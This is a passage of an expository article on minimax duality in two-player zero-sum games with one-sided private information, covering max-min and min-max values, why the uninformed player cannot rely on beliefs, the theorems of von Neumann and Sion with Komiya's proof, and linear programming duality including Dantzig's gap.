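# Minimax duality and dual games for zero-sum games with incomplete information

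## Zero-sum games with private information and their values

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff, which player 1 tries to maximize and player 2 to minimize, describes the outcome for both. The game has incomplete information if a player does not know some fact that determines the payoffs, such as the opponent's cards in poker or the target of an attack. Minimax duality relates the largest payoff that player 1 can guarantee to the smallest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1, and theorems give conditions under which the two are equal. The dual game changes the rules slightly to produce a strategy that the uninformed player can carry out.

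The theory began with a series of reports that Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports studied repeated games in which some players do not know which game they are playing. Sylvain Sorin's *Reviews and Comments*, a review of the 1995 book that made the reports easy to get, traces the model to two ideas that were new at the time, the theory of repeated games and John Harsanyi's way of modeling ignorance. In Harsanyi's approach, a random opening move selects the game according to probabilities that all players know, and only some players learn the result.

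### The basic model

Most of the theory starts from the case where only one player has private information. Chance draws a state k from a finite set with probability p_k, and these probabilities form the prior p. Both players know p, but only player 1 learns k. They then play N stages, with the state fixed throughout. At each stage, the players choose actions simultaneously and then see each other's choice. The stage payoff is the entry for those two actions in the payoff table of state k.

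Player 2 does not see the payoffs during play, because they might reveal the state. This assumption can be realistic. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, give the example of an attacker who jams a wireless network and can see which channel the network uses but cannot measure how much traffic gets through.

Nearly all of what follows uses one example with two states. In state 1 the payoff is 1 if the players choose Top and Left, and 0 otherwise. In state 2 it is 1 if they choose Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 picks the row and knows the state. Player 2 picks the column and knows only that state 1 has prior probability p.

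| | State 1, Left | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The example dates from the start of the field and matches, up to a change of payoffs that makes no strategic difference, the first case worked out in the 1966 report that Aumann (2025) reprints in *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*. If the players meet only once, player 1 should play Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, and the game is worth min(p, 1 − p). If player 1 does this in the repeated game, player 2 concludes after seeing Top that the state is 1 and plays Right from then on, so player 1 never wins again. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, calls this the dilemma of the informed player, who cannot use the information without revealing some of it.

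### Strategies

A pure strategy specifies one action for every situation the player could face. With a mixed strategy, the player draws a pure strategy at random once, before the game starts. With a behaviour strategy, the player instead randomises at each decision, with probabilities that may depend on everything the player has seen so far. Harold Kuhn proved that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent for players who forget nothing, meaning that either kind can achieve whatever the other can against any opponent. Behaviour strategies are usually easier to write down.

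Player 1's strategy, σ, gives the probability of each action for every state and every history of moves, while player 2's strategy, τ, can depend only on the history. Li and Shamma add a simplification that is important for computation. Both players can ignore player 2's past moves and still do as well as possible, because only player 1's moves can reveal information about the state.

We write γ(p, σ, τ) for the expected total payoff over the N stages when chance draws the state from p and the players use σ and τ.

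### Max-min, min-max and the gap between them

Suppose player 1 wants a guarantee. Each strategy σ has a worst case, the payoff that remains when player 2 replies as damagingly as possible, and the best of these worst cases is the max-min value:

max over σ of [ min over τ of γ(p, σ, τ) ].

Player 2 can reason the same way from the other side. Each τ has a worst case too, the most that player 1 can extract from it, and the smallest of these is the min-max value:

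min over τ of [ max over σ of γ(p, σ, τ) ].

A strategy that achieves a player's own number is a security strategy. If the two numbers agree, their common size is the value of the game, v(p). (In a game that never ends there may be no best strategy, only strategies that come closer and closer to a bound. Definitions such as the one that Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives therefore use suprema and infima in place of maxima and minima.)

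The max-min value can never exceed the min-max value. For any particular σ and τ,

min over τ′ of γ(p, σ, τ′) ≤ γ(p, σ, τ) ≤ max over σ′ of γ(p, σ′, τ).

The left end does not depend on τ and the right end does not depend on σ, so the inequality still holds when we choose σ to make the left end as large as possible and τ to make the right end as small as possible. *Minimax theorems*, a set of University of Michigan course notes, points out that this proof works for any payoff function. The order of moves also explains the inequality. The max-min value is what player 1 gets by committing to a strategy that player 2 can see before replying. For the min-max value, player 2 commits first and player 1 replies. Seeing player 2's strategy first cannot hurt player 1, so the min-max value is at least as large as the max-min value.

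The reverse inequality is the difficult part, and it is sometimes false. In the one-stage example with p = 1/2, suppose for now that neither player knows the state. Averaging the two tables gives a payoff of 1/2 for Top and Left, 1/2 for Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. With pure strategies, player 1 can guarantee only 0, because each row contains a 0, while player 2 cannot hold the payoff below 1/2, because each column contains a 1/2. If both players can randomize, player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/4 and player 2 can hold it to 1/4, so the inequality holds.

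When there is no gap, each player's problem checks the other's. Any strategy of player 1 gives a lower bound on the value and any strategy of player 2 gives an upper bound, so if somebody produces two strategies whose guarantees meet, both are optimal and no further search is needed. The two-stage version of the example, with p = 1/2 and player 1 informed again, shows how convenient this is:

- Player 1 can toss a fair coin between Top and Bottom at the first stage, whatever the state, and then play Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. The first stage yields 1/4 on average and the second 1/2, whatever player 2 does, for a total of 3/4.
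- Player 2 can toss a fair coin at the first stage, then play Left with probability 1/4 after seeing Top and with probability 3/4 after seeing Bottom. In either state, player 1's best total against this is 3/4.

So the value is 3/4. If the maxmin and minmax had differed, a computation from player 1's side would have given the payoff player 1 can guarantee, but only a bound on what player 2 can guarantee. Solving one player's problem through the other's, as duality does, would then have given a wrong answer.

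### Why player 2 cannot use the belief

There is an obvious way for player 2 to proceed: start from the prior, watch what player 1 does, update, and play well against the updated probabilities. These updated probabilities are player 2's belief. Bayes's rule gives them. If player 1 plays action a with probability x_k(a) in state k, then after seeing a the probability of state k becomes

p_k · x_k(a) / Σ_j p_j · x_j(a).

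The x's are player 1's strategy, which player 1 has no reason to disclose to player 2. In the example, suppose p = 1/2 and player 2 sees Top. The probability of state 1 then depends on player 1's strategy. It is 1 if player 1 always plays Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, 3/4 if player 1 plays Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, 1/2 if player 1 tosses a fair coin in both states, and 0 if player 1 always plays Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2. Renault notes that player 2 needs to know player 1's strategy to compute the belief, and Li and Shamma conclude that the belief cannot serve as the uninformed player's summary of the past. Player 1 knows the strategy and can therefore use the belief as a summary.

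The difficulty goes away if player 1's behaviour does not affect the belief. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) recounts a result where the belief does not depend on the strategies, so it can act as a common state and turn the game into one of perfect information. But in the games here, the belief changes because player 1's moves depend on the state.

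Some of the literature assumes, roughly, that player 2 can count on player 1 to play optimally. For example, *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) lists among its conditions that both players know the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. This assumption is a weak guide to play in two ways.

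Opponents may not play as the theory prescribes. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had 33 pairs of people play the example at the University of Strasbourg, with p = 1/2 and all payoffs multiplied by ten. In the two-stage version, the informed players averaged 3.14 points a stage, though a security strategy guarantees 3.75. They revealed their information even when they should have hidden it. A player 2 who trusted the theory and kept the belief at 1/2 would have ignored real evidence of what the informed player knew.

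The other weakness is worse, because it remains even when the belief is right. In the two-stage game, player 1's security strategy reveals nothing at the first stage, so player 2's belief stays at 1/2 after either move, and against that strategy Left and Right do equally well at the second stage. The belief therefore gives player 2 no reason to prefer one column over another. If player 2 tosses a coin at the first stage, then plays Right after Top and Left after Bottom, player 1 can switch to the bluff, playing Bottom then Top in state 1 and Top then Bottom in state 2. This wins nothing at the first stage and 1 for certain at the second. Player 2 concedes 1 instead of the 3/4 that was available, without taking an action that looked wrong given the belief. The safe strategy had to treat the two histories differently (Left with probability 1/4 after one, 3/4 after the other) although the belief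 was the same after both. Jacquemet and Koessler found the same thing in their solutions for up to five stages, where player 2's optimal play depends on the history even when the beliefs coincide.

Beliefs are still useful for finding the value. In the max-min value, player 2 knows player 1's strategy and can therefore compute the belief. Sorin describes how Aumann and Maschler used this. In a game with finitely many stages, the max-min and min-max values are equal, so one can assume that player 2 knows player 1's strategy, bound the payoff using beliefs, and still get the correct value. This argument does not give player 2 a strategy that works against an unknown opponent. For the infinitely repeated game, Aumann and Maschler needed different tools to protect player 2 against bluffing.

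The uninformed player's security strategies have received less attention than the informed player's, which have a well-developed literature. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017), which treats games whose state changes over time, cites only a few earlier papers on the uninformed player's strategies. Those papers all use the dual game, in which the uninformed player (player 2) tracks a list of payoffs, one for each state, using player 1's visible moves and player 2's own strategy.

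### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Some claims about these methods rest on proofs, and others on games solved by hand. A proof covers every game that meets its hypotheses, so the hypotheses matter as much as the conclusion. The N-stage game above has a value because it has finitely many states, actions and stages, and that argument alone does not cover infinitely long games. Solving a game by hand gives exact numbers for one set of payoffs, which can expose a mistake in a general formula or suggest a new one. However, the figure of 3/4 for two stages at p = 1/2 does not by itself show how the value behaves at other priors or over longer games.

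Aumann and Maschler found infinitely repeated games with private information on both sides in which, as Sorin reports, the max-min and min-max values differ, so no proof can establish that the two values are equal in all such games.

Ghimire and colleagues tested their solver numerically on a pursuit problem with a known exact solution, so they could measure the error directly. When no exact solution is known, one can still compute a lower bound on the game's value from player 1's strategy and an upper bound from player 2's. The gap between these bounds limits how far either strategy can be from optimal in that game. Good results on a few test games are a reason to try the method on similar ones, but they don't guarantee good results on games with more states or a longer horizon.

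## What the minimax theorems of von Neumann and Sion prove

The N-stage game has a value because of a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928. Maurice Sion's 1958 generalization covers much larger sets of strategies, including those of games that never end and the unbounded sets that arise in the theory of dual games.

### Von Neumann's theorem

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the theorem for games that fit into a finite table. The maximiser picks a row i, the minimiser picks a column j, and the payoff is the entry a_ij. Let y be the maximiser's list of probabilities for the rows and x the minimiser's list for the columns. The expected payoff is then f(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_j y_i · a_ij · x_j, and

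max over y of [ min over x of f(x, y) ] = min over x of [ max over y of f(x, y) ].

A game with a hidden state does not look like a table, but von Neumann had already shown how to turn it into one. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes the two steps. Von Neumann first let each player make a single choice from a finite list of pure strategies, or plans. He then replaced the outcomes of chance moves by their expected value. The draw of the state is a chance move, so it disappears into the entries of the table. For one stage of the two-state example, the result is:

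| Player 1's plan | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top in both states | p | 0 |
| Top in state 1, Bottom in state 2 | p | 1 − p |
| Bottom in state 1, Top in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom in both states | 0 | 1 − p |

Playing Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2 is at least as good as every other plan in both columns, so the value of the game is min(p, 1 − p). Player 1's information affects the matrix only by adding rows. If player 1 did not know the state, the only rows would be "Top in both states" and "Bottom in both states".

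Longer games work the same way with bigger tables. In the two-stage example, there is one history before the first stage and four before the second, so player 2 has 2⁵ = 32 plans. Player 1 needs one such plan for each of the two states, which gives 32² = 1,024 combinations. The table is still finite, so the theorem applies.

Von Neumann's 1928 proof already covered some nonlinear payoffs, although Simons, in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, dates the first such result to von Neumann's 1937 paper. Kjeldsen's reading of the 1928 text shows that it allowed any continuous payoff that is quasi-concave in the maximizing player's choice and quasi-convex in the minimizing player's, as long as each player chose a list of nonnegative numbers with sum at most 1. Von Neumann took the maxima and minima one coordinate at a time, so he only ever had to exchange one maximum with one minimum over an interval.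 The 1937 paper extended the result to other closed and bounded convex sets.

### Sion's theorem

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, dropped the restriction to finitely many dimensions and weakened continuity. Let the minimiser choose x from a set X and the maximiser choose y from a set Y, with a real-valued payoff f(x, y). Suppose that

- X and Y are convex subsets of linear topological spaces, and X is compact;
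- for every fixed y, the payoff is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x;
- for every fixed x, the payoff is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

Then

min over x of [ sup over y of f(x, y) ] = sup over y of [ min over x of f(x, y) ].

Each of these terms has a simple picture:

- A linear topological space is a space whose points we can add, scale and compare for nearness. Ordinary three-dimensional space is one, and so are many spaces of functions and infinite sequences.
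- A convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, as a disc does and a ring does not.
- A compact set in ordinary space is closed and bounded, like a filled triangle together with its edges. In general, compactness means that if some closed subsets have no point common to all of them, then finitely many of those subsets already have no common point.
- A quasi-convex function is a valley with a single basin. The points at or below any given height form a convex set, so the function's value between two points never exceeds the larger of the values at those points.
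- A quasi-concave function is the same picture upside down, a hill with a single summit.
- A lower semicontinuous function may jump, but at the jump it takes the lower value. An upper semicontinuous function takes the higher one.

Every convex function is quasi-convex, but many quasi-convex functions, including some useful ratios, are not convex. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) proves that a positive convex function divided by a positive concave one is quasi-convex, and uses Sion's theorem to exchange max and min for such ratios. It also extends the theorem to payoffs that can be infinite, which Sion had not allowed.

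Before Sion there were two families of proofs. One separated convex sets by a plane and required payoffs that were concave for one player and convex for the other. The other used fixed-point theorems, which allowed the weaker conditions of quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity but required continuity. Sion could use neither method, so he used a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz about sets that cover a simplex (the generalization of a triangle to any number of dimensions). Simons reports that mathematicians believed for some time that a proof required this theorem or Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

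### A short proof

In *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem*, Komiya (1988) proves the theorem in three pages without using a fixed-point theorem. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, so only the opposite inequality needs proof. For any number a below the min-max value, Komiya seeks a single strategy y₀ that yields more than a against every x. Because a can be arbitrarily close to the min-max value, finding such a y₀ for each a proves that the max-min value is at least as large. We say that x "holds y to a" if f(x, y) ≤ a.

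The first step reduces the maximiser's strategies to a finite list. For each y, let X_y be the set of x for which the payoff against y is at most a. These sets are closed because the payoff is lower semicontinuous in x. No x belongs to all of them, because such an x would keep the payoff at or below a against every y, and a is below the min-max value. By compactness, there are finitely many strategies y₁, …, yₙ whose sets have no common point. So for every x, at least one of these strategies yields more than a.

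That is not yet a guarantee, because which strategy works may depend on x. Komiya therefore merges the strategies on the list, two at a time, until one remains. To see how this works in the example, suppose that neither player knows the state, that p = 1/2, and that player 2 plays Left with probability x. The value is 1/4, so take a = 0.2. Top yields x/2, which is at most 0.2 when x ≤ 0.4. Bottom yields (1 − x)/2, which is at most 0.2 when x ≥ 0.6, so no x holds both payoffs to 0.2 or less.

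Suppose player 1 plays Top with probability z, and z falls from 1 to 0. At z = 1, the values of x that keep the payoff at or below 0.2 form the interval from 0 to 0.4. This set shrinks as z falls, until at z = 0.6 it contains only x = 0. At z = 0.4 it contains only x = 1, and it grows as z falls further. For z strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 the set is empty, so if player 1 chooses z = 0.5, for example, the payoff is more than 0.2 whatever player 2 does.

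To see that such a gap always appears, suppose y₁ and y₂ are two strategies such that no x satisfies both f(x, y₁) ≤ a and f(x, y₂) ≤ a. The larger of f(x, y₁) and f(x, y₂) attains a minimum over X, because X is compact and both functions are lower semicontinuous. This minimum is above a, so we can choose b strictly between a and the minimum. Let A be the set of x with f(x, y₁) ≤ b, and B the set of x with f(x, y₂) ≤ b. Both sets are closed, and they are disjoint.

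Suppose, for contradiction, that for every mixture z on the segment from y₁ to y₂, which lies in Y because Y is convex, some x satisfies f(x, z) ≤ a. By quasi-concavity in y, f(x, z) is at least the smaller of f(x, y₁) and f(x, y₂). Any x with f(x, z) ≤ b therefore satisfies f(x, y₁) ≤ b or f(x, y₂) ≤ b, so it lies in A or in B. By quasi-convexity in x, the set of all x with f(x, z) ≤ b is convex and therefore connected. Since A and B are closed and disjoint, this set lies entirely in A or entirely in B.

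We color z red if the piece lies in A and blue if it lies in B, so y₁ is red and y₂ is blue. If a sequence of red points approaches z, we pick an x that holds z to a. Since f is upper semicontinuous in y, this x holds to b all red points close enough to z. So x lies in A, and z is red too. The red points therefore form a closed set, and by the same argument so do the blue points. But a segment cannot be the union of two disjoint nonempty closed sets. So for some mixture z, no x holds z to a.

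For a longer list y₁, …, yₙ, Komiya first considers only the x against which yₙ yields at most a. If there are none, yₙ can serve as y₀. Otherwise these x form a smaller compact convex set, and against each of them at least one of y₁, …, yₙ₋₁ yields more than a. By induction, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁ can be merged into one strategy y′ that yields more than a against every x in this set. Against every x outside it, yₙ yields more than a. So at least one of y′ and yₙ yields more than a against each x, and merging these two gives y₀.

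### Why one compact set is enough

Komiya uses the compactness of X to get the finite list and to ensure that the minima exist. The proof uses only that list and the segments between its members from Y, and these are compact even if Y is not. Sion's argument is similar. He first proved the theorem for two compact sets. For the case where only one set is compact, he picked a finite list from the other and worked with the mixtures of its members.

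If Y is compact and X is not, applying the theorem to −f with the players exchanged gives the same equality, with a maximum over y and an infimum over x. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) points out that the worst case, sup over y of f(x, y), is lower semicontinuous in x, so it has a minimiser if X is compact. A player whose strategy set is not compact may have no best strategy.

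This matters for the dual game, where one side chooses a prior and the other a list of numbers. Fix a prior p, and let one side choose a prior q to maximise, and the other side a vector μ to minimise,

v(q) + μ · (q − p).

The priors q form a compact simplex, and μ can be any list of real numbers, one for each state. The payoff is linear in μ. It is concave in q because the value is a concave function of the prior, as Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton recall in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (2014). So Sion's theorem applies, even though the set of possible μ is unbounded.

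The exchange is useful because μ is unbounded. If q differs from p in any state, the minimising side can choose μ to make the payoff arbitrarily low. The maximising side must therefore choose q = p, and the max-min value is v(p). If we had capped μ to make both sets compact, we would first have had to show that the cap was high enough not to change this value.

Calder (2025) takes that route in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*. His basic theorem requires both sets to be compact. When one set is unbounded, he assumes that the payoff is quadratic in the unbounded variable and shows that the search can then be restricted to a ball. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) pairs a compact set of probability distributions with a convex set of gambles. This is the same pairing as in the dual game, and Sion's theorem applies to it directly.

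If the payoff is concave for the maximiser and convex for the minimiser, it only needs to be semicontinuous in the strategy of the player whose set is compact. Sion derives this result, a theorem of Kneser and Fan, from his own. He also shows, with an example on the unit square, that if the payoff is only quasi-concave and quasi-convex, dropping semicontinuity on one side can create a gap between the maximin and the minimax. *A noncompact minimax theorem* (Ha, 1981) generalizes Sion's theorem to cases where neither set is compact.

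### Applying the theorem to games with private information

Expected payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy. For example, if a player tosses a fair coin to choose between two plans before the game, the expected payoff is the average of the two plans' expected payoffs. Linearity implies both quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity.

Behaviour strategies do not have this property, although they are the natural way to describe play. Suppose the state is 1 in the two-stage example, and player 2 plays Right at the first stage and Left at the second. Player 1 then wins 1 by playing Top at the second stage, whatever happened before. Compare two behaviour strategies for player 1:

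- play Top at the first stage, then Top after Top and Bottom after Bottom;
- play Bottom at the first stage, then Bottom after Top and Top after Bottom.

Both end with Top and yield 1. Averaging their probabilities at each decision gives a strategy that tosses a fair coin every time and yields only 1/2. The payoff is lower at this midpoint than at either end, so it is not even quasi-concave, and Sion's theorem does not apply to behaviour strategies written this way.

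Kuhn's theorem solves the problem by showing that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Mixing the two plans with a single coin toss before the game yields 1, and the behaviour strategy that tosses a fair coin at the first stage and then always plays Top has the same effect. In general, the behaviour strategy considers only the plans consistent with the player's own earlier moves, and it plays an action with probability equal to the share of those plans' total weight that falls on plans choosing that action. We can therefore prove that the value exists with mixed strategies and then carry the result over to behaviour strategies.

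The player must remember those earlier moves, a condition known as perfect recall. Suppose player 1 forgot the first move before making the second. A mixed strategy could still choose Top twice or Bottom twice, each with probability 1/2. No behaviour strategy could reproduce this, because the second choice could not depend on the first. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) notes that the theorem fails without perfect recall. In the repeated games here, players remember everything they have seen and done, so the condition holds.

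Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton's dual game raises a similar issue. Player 1 also chooses the state in this game, and the payoff multiplies the probability of each state by the strategy that player 1 uses in it. The payoff is linear again if we describe player 1's choice by joint probabilities of states and plans.

A game with a finite horizon has a value by von Neumann's theorem, because its payoffs form a finite table. An infinite game has infinitely many plans, so the theorem does not apply directly. In the discounted game, stage t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1) for some λ between 0 and 1, so later stages count less. Renault uses Sion's theorem to show that this game has a value.

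Each history offers finitely many actions, and there are countably many histories. The strategies therefore form a compact set if two strategies count as close when they prescribe nearly the same behaviour through some late stage. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (2014) gives the standard argument. Mixed strategies also form a compact set, because the probability distributions over a compact set of plans are compact in a suitable sense.

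The payoff is continuous because later stages are discounted. If stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the stages after T contribute at most (1 − λ)^T in total. With λ = 0.1, two plans that agree for the first 50 stages give payoffs within about 0.005 of each other. A long-run average has no such bound, because no finite number of stages affects it. The theorem therefore does not cover games with long-run average payoffs, including Aumann and Maschler's examples without a value.

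The hypotheses for exchanging max and min can be checked one at a time:

| Condition | Role in Komiya's proof | Source in a discounted game |
|---|---|---|
| X convex, payoff quasi-convex in x | The x that hold z to b form one piece | Mixed strategies |
| Y convex, payoff quasi-concave in y | Mixtures lie in Y, and holding z to b means holding y₁ or y₂ to b | Mixed strategies |
| X compact | A finite list is enough, and minima exist | Finite action sets |
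| Payoff lower semicontinuous in x | The sets X_y are closed, and minima exist | Discounting |
| Payoff upper semicontinuous in y | The red and blue sets are closed | Discounting |

Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton avoid Sion's theorem here by cutting the game off at a stage after which the remaining payoffs total at most ε. The shortened game is finite, so it has a value by von Neumann's theorem. The max-min and min-max values of the full game each lie within ε of that value, so they differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, they are equal. This argument works for any stage weights that add up to 1, and with private information on both sides. By compactness, both players also have strategies that achieve the value exactly.

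Sion's theorem also applies if the state changes during play. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) uses it for a game where only player 1 sees the current state and the state follows a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.

### Existence without a method

The theorem guarantees that player 2 has a security strategy, but it does not identify one. Komiya obtains the finite list from compactness, which gives no procedure for finding its members. Komiya also proves by contradiction that the right mixture z exists, which does not show where on the segment it lies. According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann's proof also relies on indirect arguments at the crucial step.

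Calder's proof comes closer to a method for finding optimal strategies. When both players' strategies are optimal, the payoff after any switch by the maximiser alone is no higher than the payoff after any switch by the minimiser alone. For any pair of strategies, Calder squares the violations of this condition and integrates them over all possible switches. He then shows that the pair with the smallest total has no violations. In principle, one could search for the optimal strategies by minimising this integral. But in the two-stage example the integral would run over more than a thousand dimensions, because player 1 has 1,024 plans. With three stages, player 1 has 2⁴² plans, or about 4.4 trillion, which is too many even to write out the table.

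The theorem also deals with one prior at a time. It gives a value v(p) for each prior p, but a separate argument is needed to show how v(p) varies with p. For a finite table of manageable size, linear programming is a practical way to find both the value and the strategies. Von Stengel (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, writes each player's problem as a linear program whose solution is a security strategy.

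## Linear programs for finite games and what their dual variables mean

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to constraints that are linear equations or inequalities. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. These dual variables, or multipliers, measure how much each constraint affects the optimal value. In a game with a hidden state, a multiplier can be the probability that the other player takes an action, a belief about the state, or the payoff player 1 can expect in one state.

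### Strong duality

Suppose we want to maximise 3z subject to 2z ≤ 8 and z ≥ 0. Multiplying the first constraint by 1.5 gives 3z ≤ 12, so the maximum is at most 12, and z = 4 reaches it. The multiplier 1.5 is also the rate at which the maximum rises with the limit, so raising the limit from 8 to 9 raises the maximum by 1.5.

The general problem is to choose a list of nonnegative numbers z that maximises c·z subject to Az ≤ d. Multiply the constraints by nonnegative numbers w and add them up. If every variable ends up with a coefficient at least as large as in c (in symbols Aᵀw ≥ c, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged), then every feasible z, meaning every z that satisfies the constraints, has

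c·z ≤ w·Az ≤ w·d.

The dual program minimises the bound d·w subject to Aᵀw ≥ c and w ≥ 0. Weak duality is the fact that c·z never exceeds d·w for feasible z and w. Strong duality is the theorem that if both programs have feasible solutions, then some feasible z and w give c·z = d·w, and both are therefore optimal. The two inequalities above then hold as equalities, so a constraint that holds with strict inequality must have multiplier zero. This is called complementary slackness.

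The usual proof of strong duality rests on a lemma that Gyula Farkas published in 1902. If the equations Az = d have no solution with z ≥ 0, then there are multipliers w with Aᵀw ≥ 0 and w·d < 0. Such multipliers prove that no solution exists, because any z ≥ 0 with Az = d would make w·d = w·Az ≥ 0. Von Stengel applies a version of the lemma for inequalities to three conditions: z is feasible, w is feasible, and d·w ≤ c·z. If no pair met all three, the lemma's multipliers would either violate weak duality or show how to improve one program without limit, which the other program's feasible solution rules out. This proof covers programs with finitely many variables and constraints, whereas infinite programs can have a gap between the primal and dual optimal values.

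### The minimax theorem from strong duality

From here on, x stands for player 1's probabilities and y for player 2's. Take a game with payoff table a_ij, where player 1 plays row i with probability x_i and player 2 plays column j with probability y_j. Against a given y, no mixture of rows beats the best single row, because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its rows. Player 2's worst case is therefore the smallest number v that is at least as large as every row's payoff, and player 2 solves

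minimise v subject to Σ_j a_ij · y_j ≤ v for every row i, Σ_j y_j = 1, y ≥ 0.

Player 1 solves the mirror image:

maximise u subject to Σ_i x_i · a_ij ≥ u for every column j, Σ_i x_i = 1, x ≥ 0.

These programs are dual to each other. We can bound v from below by multiplying player 2's row constraints by nonnegative weights and adding them. The weights must sum to 1 for the coefficient of v to be 1, so they form a mixed strategy x. This gives v ≥ Σ_j y_j · (Σ_i x_i · a_ij), and the right-hand side is at least the smallest column payoff under x, which is the payoff x guarantees player 1. Finding the best multipliers for player 2's program is therefore the same problem as finding player 1's security strategy.

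Both programs are feasible, since any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints when v is large enough or u is small enough. Strong duality then gives u = v at the optimum, which is von Neumann's theorem, and a linear programming solver returns both strategies and the value. By complementary slackness, player 1 uses only rows whose expected payoff against player 2's security strategy is exactly v.

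### Dantzig's gap

In October 1947, George Dantzig described his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality that Dantzig later called "eye-popping". Von Neumann conjectured that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. In 1951 Dantzig published the missing direction of this equivalence, a way to turn any linear program into a game.

In Dantzig's game both players have the same actions: one for each constraint, one for each variable, and one extra. The payoffs to the maximiser are

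| | Constraints (w) | Variables (z) | Extra (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 0 | A | −d |
| Variables | −Aᵀ | 0 | c |
| Extra | dᵀ | −cᵀ | 0 |

If the players swap roles, every payoff changes sign, so the game's value is 0. By the minimax theorem, the minimiser has probabilities (w, z, t) that hold every row to 0 or less:

Az ≤ t·d, Aᵀw ≥ t·c, d·w ≤ c·z.

If t > 0, then z/t and w/t are feasible, and they are optimal by the last inequality and weak duality. If t = 0 and d·w < c·z, at least one of the two programs is infeasible. If t = 0 and d·w = c·z, we can conclude nothing about either program from the strategy.

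This happens because probabilities sum to 1, while the solutions of a program can be arbitrarily large. The number t sets the scale, and t = 0 corresponds to a solution infinitely far away. Von Stengel gives the example of maximising z₂ subject to z₂ ≤ 1, with z₁ and z₂ nonnegative. The variable z₁ appears in neither the objective nor the constraint, so its row and column in the game contain only zeros. Playing that column with certainty is optimal and has t = 0, even though z₂ = 1 with any nonnegative z₁ solves the program. Another optimal strategy puts probability 1/3 on each of the other three columns and yields the solution z₂ = 1. The minimax theorem guarantees that an optimal strategy exists, but not that it yields a solution. Perturbing the program slightly does not help either, because adding a tiny multiple of z₁ to the objective makes the program unbounded.

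Dantzig acknowledged the uncovered case. Textbooks handled it by using a version of Farkas's lemma to show that a useful strategy always exists. Adler (2010), in *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games*, objects that this is close to a tautology, because Farkas's lemma proves strong duality without any game. Von Stengel strengthens the objection by showing that assuming such a strategy exists is enough to prove Farkas's lemma.

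Adler offers two repairs. In a version of the game for linear equations, he shows that an uninformative strategy always contains a direction in which the feasible set, if nonempty, is unbounded, as it is along z₁ in the example. One repair caps the sum of the variables at a number too large to affect feasibility, which removes all such directions, and then solves a single game. The other uses the direction to eliminate variables and solves a smaller game, repeating this at most once for each variable. The cap is easy to compute for rational data, but no fast method is known for arbitrary real data, where elimination still works.

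Brooks and Reny (2023), in *A canonical game*, point out that Adler needs strong duality to show that his single capped game works, and that he derives strong duality from the minimax theorem in a separate chain of lemmas. They construct one game that serves the same purpose as Adler's and also proves strong duality. The minimiser tries to exhibit a pair of optimal solutions, and the maximiser tries to rule one out by finding a weighted combination of the constraints that nothing can satisfy. The value is 0 if an optimal pair exists, and the minimiser's optimal strategy then provides one. Otherwise the value is positive, and the maximiser's optimal strategy provides such a combination.

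Von Stengel gets a similar result by adding one row to Dantzig's table. The row's payoff is the total probability on constraints and variables minus L·t, for a large L, so a minimiser who sets t = 0 loses 1 in that row. L = 3 is enough in the example with z₁ and z₂, where the strategy of three equal probabilities gives a payoff of −1/3 in the new row and stays optimal. His general formula, which must work for every program of that size with coefficients of at most 1, gives L = 97.

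In each of these games, both players' strategies mix solutions of the two programs. Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, separate the solutions for programs in which all entries of c and d are positive. They divide each entry of A by the corresponding entries of d and c and use the result as the payoff table. One player's strategy then solves the program, the other's solves the dual, and the value of the game is the reciprocal of the program's optimal value. For the program at the start of this section, whose maximum was 12, the table has the single entry 2/(8 × 3) = 1/12. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) extends the equivalence to games with infinitely many pure strategies.

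The gap does no harm to the theory of games with private information, which only ever uses duality to solve games.

### One stage with a private state

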